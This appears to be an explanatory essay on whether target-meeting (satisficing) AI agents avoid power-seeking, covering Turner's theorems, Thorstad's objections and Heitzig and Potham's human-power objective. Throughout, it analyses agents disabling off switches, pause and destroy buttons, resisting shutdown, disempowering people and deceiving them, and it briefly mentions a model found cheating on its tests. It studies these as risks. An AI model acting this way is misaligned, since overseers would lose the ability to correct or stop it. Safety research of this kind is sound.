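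The argument in this form fails when the target has an upper limit. With packs of fifteen, an apple maximiser brings home 30 apples, too many for a household that wants an average of 19 to 23. But the robot could put a maximiser in charge with probability 0.7 and otherwise stay at home, which gives an average of 21 apples for 21 euros. It could also build a machine that maximises the probability of an acceptable result on each trip.

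Whether the robot would hand control to a maximiser depends on how it chooses its candidates. The disordering potential might not prevent this, because doing so can leave the future with very little disorder if the maximiser is predictable. Staying close to the household's habits is a better safeguard, since it rules out actions that people never take. But it works only if the world model distinguishes handing over to a maximiser from ordinary actions such as running a program or hiring a contractor.

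The SatisfIA team acknowledges that it has not solved this problem, which it links to reflective stability, or whether an agent would keep its own design if it could change it. One remedy the team mentions is an additional rule against causing other agents to maximise, but it considers this beyond the project's present scope. To follow such a rule, the agent would need to know how other systems make decisions, because by the team's own definition, behaviour alone doesn't show whether a system is a maximiser.

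## Do target-meeting agents seek power?

An agent that neither maximises anything nor uses a maximiser could still be dangerous if it gathered power while pursuing its target. Power here means the ability to achieve many different goals. An agent seeks power when it prefers actions that keep more outcomes available to it, or that give it more resources or control. Money, computers and staying switched on help with almost any goal, so many researchers expect capable agents to pursue them whatever their final goals are. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence, and Nick Bostrom gave a leading statement of it in 2012.

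In a story by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture, turns the planet and everyone on it into computers. The machine's target is limited to one proof, so giving an agent a limited target instead of a reward to maximise may not make it safe.

### Why most rewards favour keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove a version of this idea for Markov decision processes. They assume that the agent follows an optimal policy and that its reward depends only on the state it is in. They define the power of a state $s$ as

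$$\mathrm{POWER}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb E_R\bigl[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\bigr].$$

Here $V^*_R(s)$ is the most reward the agent can expect to collect from $s$ onwards if its reward function is $R$, and the average is over many possible reward functions. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the current reward, which the agent can't influence. The factor in front keeps the result finite as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1.

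Suppose every state has a random reward between 0 and 1. In this model, an agent in a terminal state stays there forever and collects the same reward at each step. That reward is 1/2 on average, so the state's power is 1/2. If the agent can move to either of two states and stay there, it picks the one with the higher reward. The higher of two random rewards averages 2/3, so the power is 2/3. With three states to choose from, the power is 3/4.

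An agent doesn't always prefer more power. If its reward function gives reward only for being switched off, switching off is optimal. Turner and colleagues therefore compare how many reward functions favour each action. For any reward function, they list all the ways of reassigning its rewards to different states. "Most" reward functions favour one action over another if, in every such list, at least as many entries strictly favour the first action as strictly favour the second.

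Their best-known example is the video game Pac-Man, where the player dies by walking into a ghost. A simplified version has three end states (death, an apple and a cherry) with rewards of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, and staying alive is better in the other four. The general proof works by swapping rewards. Whenever death has the highest reward, swapping its reward with the cherry's gives a reward function that favours staying alive. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so those that favour death can't be in the majority.

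The exchange works only if the larger set of options contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one. Having more options isn't enough when chance is involved. Suppose an agent can take an apple or enter one of two raffles. One raffle gives a pear with 30% probability and a plum with 70%, and the other reverses those odds. Two of the three fruits are worth 10 and the third is worth nothing. In two of the three possible cases, the apple is worth 10 and beats both raffles, because the better raffle averages only 7.

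The most important result is about shutdown, which a model of a task usually represents as a terminal state, from which the agent can't reach any other. Turner and colleagues prove that if the agent could stay in at least one other state, then under most reward functions, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward has no reason to prefer shutdown. They conclude that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if the agents were physically able to. They also conjecture that optimal agents that give enough weight to future reward tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

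"Most" can mean as little as half in these theorems. They also assume that the agent is optimal, which real agents rarely are, and that the environment is finite and fully observable.

### From maximisers to satisficers

Turner and Prasad Tadepalli drop the assumption of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They consider any decision rule with an adjustable setting, such as a utility function. The rule is retargetable from a set of outcomes $A$ to another set $B$ if a fixed rearrangement turns every setting under which the rule favours $A$ into one under which it favours $B$. If $n$ rearrangements do this and never produce the same setting twice, the rule favours $B$ under at least $n$ times as many settings as it favours $A$. A rule that chooses $A$ whatever its setting is not retargetable.

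The appendix applies this to a satisficer that chooses at random among all options above a threshold, and to a quantilizer whose base distribution makes every option equally likely. One argument covers both. Let $\phi$ be an exchange of outcomes that turns $A$ into a part of $B$ and leaves the full set of options unchanged. If we exchange the outcomes and also their utilities, every option keeps its expected utility. A rule that considers only expected utilities then assigns the same probabilities as before. Let $p(X\mid u)$ be the probability that the rule chooses from $X$ under the utility function $u$. If the rule favours $A$ under $u$, then

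$$p(B\mid\phi u)\ge p(\phi A\mid\phi u)=p(A\mid u)>p(B\mid u)\ge p(\phi A\mid u)=p(A\mid\phi u),$$

so it favours $B$ under the exchanged utilities $\phi u$. The outer inequalities hold because $\phi A$ is part of $B$.

For Pac-Man with utilities of 10, 5 and 0, and a satisficer with a threshold of 3, the probabilities of staying alive are:

| Utility of death | Maximiser | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|
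| 10 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The satisficer favours staying alive in two of the six orders and favours neither life nor death in the other four. On average it stays alive exactly as often as the maximiser, but its tendency to stay alive is spread over more utility functions.

The result for quantilizers is less worrying because Taylor proposed using a trusted base distribution, not a uniform one. If people evade shutdown on one occasion in a thousand, a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ that draws from their behaviour does so on at most one in a hundred. But Turner points out that users who find the result dull will probably run the quantilizer again until it does something interesting, so the base distribution also has to be safe among the interesting plans.

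In a forum post about this work, Turner claimed that no clever scheme based on expected utility escapes the tendency to seek power. He said this also applies to agents that accept only plans with an expected utility of exactly 1, which sounds much like an aspiration. Heitzig replied that he could not find a formal proof, and that the argument seemed to rely on the agent choosing uniformly at random from some set of policies. Heitzig's agents are supposed to choose by explicit safety criteria instead.

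*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* contains a formal proof that doesn't require uniform choice. For example, it also covers agents that take better options with exponentially higher probability. It does require that the agent's choice depend only on the options' expected utilities. The agent of Dima and colleagues can pick its candidates by any procedure, including one that checks how much control an action would give it. Exchanging outcomes can change the result of that check, so the equalities in the proof no longer hold. Heitzig is therefore right that the theorem doesn't cover his agents, though this alone doesn't show that they avoid power.

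### Two doors

A small example, not taken from any of these papers, shows how much the answer depends on the criterion. An agent stands in front of two doors. One leads to a single end state, such as being switched off, and the other leads to a room from which it can reach any of three others. Of the four end states, $k$ chosen at random are acceptable.

A maximiser has one favourite end state, which is in the room in 3/4 of cases. An agent that picks at random among the acceptable end states also enters the room with average probability 3/4, because on average three quarters of them are there. An agent that takes the single exit whenever it is acceptable enters the room with probability $1-k/4$, where $k$ is the number of acceptable end states. An agent with the opposite preference enters the room whenever it contains an acceptable end state.

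| Acceptable end states | Maximiser | Random choice | Prefers the single exit | Prefers the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 75% | 75% | 25% | 100% |
| 4 | 75% | 75% | 0% | 100% |

A target only lets the agent choose how to meet it, and a bad criterion for that choice can make the agent seek more power than a maximiser does. The disordering potential criterion would favour the single exit here. If only one end state is acceptable, the criterion makes no difference.

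How often the agent enters the room depends on the share of end states that are acceptable, not their number. If the room leads to 999 of the 1,000 end states and 10 of the 1,000 are acceptable, even an agent that prefers the single exit enters the room 99 per cent of the time. But this assumes that the acceptable end states are placed at random, which isn't true of ordinary tasks. For example, a robot can buy 21 apples and then let someone switch it off.

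An agent that aims for an average can also mix plans that enter the room with plans that avoid it. Suppose the single exit brings no apples, the end states in the room bring 2, 4 and 6, and the target is an average of 3. The agent can always enter the room and collect 2 or 4 apples with equal probability. It can also take the single exit half the time and otherwise enter the room and collect 6. The second plan halves the number of visits to the room but raises the standard deviation from 1 apple to 3. A criterion against power can therefore favour a plan with more extreme results.

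Heitzig regards measures of the agent's power, resources or control at each step as an important class of safety criteria. The main difficulty is that counting every state a capable agent could reach may take far too long. He has suggested approximating the count with a measure of how far apart the possible future states are. The agent could calculate this measure backwards, as it does its expected Totals.

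### A few trillion paperclips

One reader of Heitzig's research agenda argued that the real problem is conflicting goals rather than maximisation. If people find out that an agent wants to make just a few trillion paperclips, they may try to shut it down, so its most reliable way to get the paperclips made could be to remove people's ability to interfere. The reader therefore regards quantilizers as a dead end, since an agent can pursue a goal much too far for humanity's good long before taking it to its logical extreme.

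Heitzig agrees that conflicting goals are a severe problem. He describes aspirations as a potentially necessary part of safety, not a complete plan. In his view, an AI system's goals should come from tasks that an authorised person gives it, so a conflict between the system and humanity is ultimately a conflict between people. This is why he wants the system to refuse the paperclip order. For the most powerful systems, he suggests a human jury might have to approve each plan, as in the Open Agency Architecture proposal. He expects such a jury to reject almost every order to maximise something.

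These answers shift much of the work from the decision algorithm to whoever checks the tasks. An algorithm that only tests whether a target is feasible would accept the paperclip order, which is feasible. To refuse it, the system needs some estimate of what other people want, the kind of knowledge the SatisfIA team hoped to do without. A jury could supply that knowledge, but only if it understood the plans it was approving.

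### Certainty and the off switch

An agent that maximises its chance of making enough paperclips can always use more control, so Heitzig wants targets to set the probability of success well below 100 per cent. A target for the exact average further weakens the incentive to gain control, because exceeding the target is as bad as falling short of it.

Suppose a machine can make up to 1,000 paperclips, and its target is an average of 600. There is a 10 per cent chance that someone switches it off before it starts. The machine doesn't need to prevent this, because it can meet its target by making 667 paperclips whenever it runs (0.9 · 667 is about 600). If the chance of a switch-off rises to 20 per cent, it can compensate by making 750.

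This works only while the machine has spare capacity. At a 40 per cent chance of a switch-off, it has to make all 1,000 paperclips whenever it runs to average 600. Above 40 per cent, it can reach that average only by making a switch-off less likely. A user who demands at least 600 paperclips with 99 per cent probability causes the same problem immediately, because the 10 per cent chance of a switch-off is already too high.

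Even with spare capacity, the machine can also meet the target by disabling the switch and making exactly 600 paperclips. An exact average removes one reason to disable the switch, but the agent may still disable it if its criterion for choosing between acceptable actions favours doing so. Minimising the variance of the Total is one such criterion. With the switch intact, the machine makes 667 paperclips or none, and the standard deviation is 200. With the switch disabled, the standard deviation is zero. A designer who adds this criterion to get reliable results would give the machine a reason to prevent its own shutdown.

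### Doubts about the theorems

Some philosophers doubt that the theorems show much about real agents, whether they maximise or not. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that "power is useful for many goals" doesn't imply "many agents will pursue power", let alone that they will pursue so much of it that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

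An aspiration agent is less restrained than Thorstad. Its target takes priority over its safety criteria, so it would rob the bank if that were the only way to get the required sum, unless the aspiration itself limited robberies.

Thorstad first objects that Turner and colleagues' theorems concern shutdown, while the worry is about agents that disempower people. They define an agent as gaining power whenever it is better placed to achieve its goals, even if those goals are to benefit humanity or save the whales. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who agrees that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open but argues that disempowering humans could close off options, for example by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. An agent could also tend to keep options available without tending to make them as secure as possible.

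Turner gives an informal reason why the counting argument should also favour control over people. An agent that cares about what happens in many parts of the world can set each part as it likes only if nobody else has a say. Having to cooperate with people leaves it with fewer combinations to choose from. Deception is one way for it to gain control over them. This reasoning is not a theorem, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't formally understand when power-seeking disempowers other agents.

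In another objection, Thorstad imagines that designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If so, designers could remove the danger just by telling agents about Dreamland. Anyone who replies that a clever agent would treat these states as much the same has given up the counting argument, because the number of states no longer matters.

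This objection seems right about how the model divides the world into states, and it also affects safety criteria. For example, Dreamland would count as extremely dangerous under disordering potential.

Thorstad's last objection is that rearranging an agent's rewards shows little about the actual agent. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If the values he gives to these two outcomes were swapped, he would be a robber, and if blackmail and murder were added to the list, most ways of rearranging his values would make him a criminal. But that doesn't mean he could easily have become one, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random. Training doesn't assign an AI system's goals at random either.

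Turner and colleagues partly concede this. They say that counting is a reasonable guide only when we have no other information, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

The work on retargetable agents also replies that useful training methods are retargetable by design. Its example is the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an early learning algorithm called DQN never leaves the first room, whatever rewards are given to the items in the game. A better explorer can find both the key in the first room and a sword further on, so swapping their rewards changes where it goes. If developers want systems they can direct to many tasks, the rearranged goals are real possibilities. How likely training is to produce the harmful ones remains an open question.

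Thorstad also argues that modern language models understand human values too well to make crude mistakes. He asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for the right reasons. This is weak evidence, because what a model says in conversation may not match what it does during a task. The two small models in the potato task followed the right rule for a while, then stopped, and METR found a much newer model cheating on its tests.

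Turner has become more sceptical of his early work. In a 2023 note at the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, he says the post's narrow technical claims are correct but calls it "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gives an unrealistic picture of what rewards do in training. He considers the later work on retargetable agents more realistic about this.

If the critics are right, nobody has shown that maximisers seek dangerous amounts of power by default, and avoiding power becomes a weaker reason to prefer aspirations. If the theorems apply to real agents, a target alone doesn't stop an agent from seeking power, as the satisficer shows. Either way, a designer who wants an agent to avoid power has to specify that explicitly.

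### Making human power the objective

Heitzig has also tried having an agent look after people's power instead of limiting its own. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) describe a robot that considers many goals a person might have and estimates how well the person could achieve each of them, without trying to learn what the person wants.

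A goal is a set of states that the person might like to bring about, such as being in a particular place at the end of the day. Let $V_h(s,g)$ be the probability that person $h$ would achieve goal $g$ from state $s$ if they tried. With the paper's preferred settings, the person's power in bits is

$$W_h(s)=\log_2\sum_g V_h(s,g)^2.$$

If a person can choose freely and reliably between two outcomes, the sum is 2 and the power is 1 bit. With eight such outcomes, the power is 3 bits. Because the probabilities are squared, outcomes the person can't reliably achieve add much less to the sum. Suppose the person can only choose between two coin tosses, each with two possible outcomes of its own. Each of the four goals is then achievable with probability 1/2, so the sum is 4 · (1/2)² = 1 and the power is 0 bits.

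The probabilities allow for human limitations, since the robot assumes that people act partly from habit, make mistakes, and follow social norms. It also assumes that people prepare for the worst action the robot hasn't ruled out, which gives the robot a reason to make promises. If it labels its buttons and commits to doing what the labels describe, people can plan, and this raises their power.

To combine the power of several people, the robot uses

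$$U(s)=-\Bigl(\sum_h 2^{-W_h(s)}\Bigr)^{1.1}$$

and adds up the expected values of $U$ over time, with a discount for later ones. The formula favours people with little power. If two people have 1 bit each, the sum in the brackets is ½ + ½ = 1. Taking away one person's last choice raises that person's term to 1, so the sum exceeds 1 however much power the other person gains. Heitzig and Potham present this as protection for a person's last binary choice.

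The protection fails in larger groups. With three people at 1 bit each, the sum is 1.5. If the robot takes one person's last choice away and raises the other two to 3 bits, the sum falls to 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25, which the robot prefers. A firm limit for each person would have to come from outside the formula.

### What the robot would do

In one simple situation that Heitzig and Potham analyse, a robot with this objective can offer a person any number of options. It limits the number because people make more mistakes with long menus. The best number is about $(e^\beta-1)/(\zeta-1)$, where $\beta$ measures how accurately the person chooses and $\zeta$ is the exponent in the power formula. For $\zeta=2$ and $\beta=3$, this gives about 19 options. In the same model, the person picks the option they want only about 53 per cent of the time from 19 options, compared with 83 per cent from five, so a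 user who values reliability might want a larger $\zeta$.

The robot also asks for confirmation before carrying out an order, because this catches mistakes and keeps the decision open a little longer. In one calculation, with a human error rate of 10 per cent, it asks twice and then obeys. When it divides resources between two people, it usually prefers equal shares.

Other results are less reassuring. If the robot has a pause button and a destroy button, it will generally disable the destroy button unless it thinks people are very unlikely to press it, because a destroyed robot can't help anyone. If it thinks it empowers people a great deal, it may also disable the pause button. A robot that does research for people can gain more power than they do if it can use findings they don't understand. It might also give people false beliefs about one another when this helps them achieve more.

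The objective was meant to protect people from power-seeking machines, yet it gives the robot an instrumental reason to stay switched on. Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase total human power. But the robot uses its own formula and world model to judge this, and they warn that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model. As one remedy, they suggest making the robot assume a small chance that it will start to act at random or against people's power, which would give it a reason to keep people from depending on it.

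The paper's one experiment puts a robot and a simulated person in a small grid world. A locked door separates the person from part of the grid, and only the robot can fetch the key. The robot receives no reward for any particular goal and treats every open cell as a place the person might want to reach. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour when the robot doesn't know the person's goal, but a world with one person and one door can't test conflicts between people or a robot's incentive to disable a button. Heitzig and Potham call for tests in large environments with real people, and for independent attempts to make the approach fail. Heitzig has recruited participants for an AI Safety Camp project on safety through empowerment.

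### Soft maximisation and the rule against maximising

The objective departs from the SatisfIA team's rule against maximising functions of the state of the world. Human power, as Heitzig and Potham define it, is such a function, and their robot treats more of it as better, however much people already have.

Their safeguard is to maximise softly. If $Q(s,a)$ is the long-term value of an action, which is always negative here, the robot takes the action with a probability proportional to $(-Q(s,a))^{-\beta_r}$, with $\beta_r=5$ in the experiment. An action twice as bad as another is therefore 32 times less likely, and one ten times as bad is 100,000 times less likely. This improves on the softmin rule with a fixed ratio between the probabilities of the best and worst actions, because a larger disaster gets a smaller probability. If one action is just 1 per cent worse than another, the robot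 takes the better one only about 5 per cent more often.

Heitzig and Potham have the robot choose partly at random for the same reason that the SatisfIA team avoided maximisation. Their formula may leave out some important aspect of power, and full maximisation could then drive that aspect to a terrible level, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. But randomness gives only limited protection against such an omission. If an action looks ten times better than the alternatives because the formula ignores its harm, the robot will take it almost every time.

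An aspiration could use the same measure without the open-ended objective. A household could ask its robot for 21 apples on average and also require that everyone's expected power at the end of the task is no lower than if the robot had stayed at home. Each person's power would be an additional evaluation metric with a lower limit, so the robot could not offset one person's loss with gains for others. The robot would have no reason to increase anyone's power beyond that limit, so it would have less reason to protect itself for their sake. It would also do less good than Heitzig and Potham hope for, since it could leave the door in the grid world locked.
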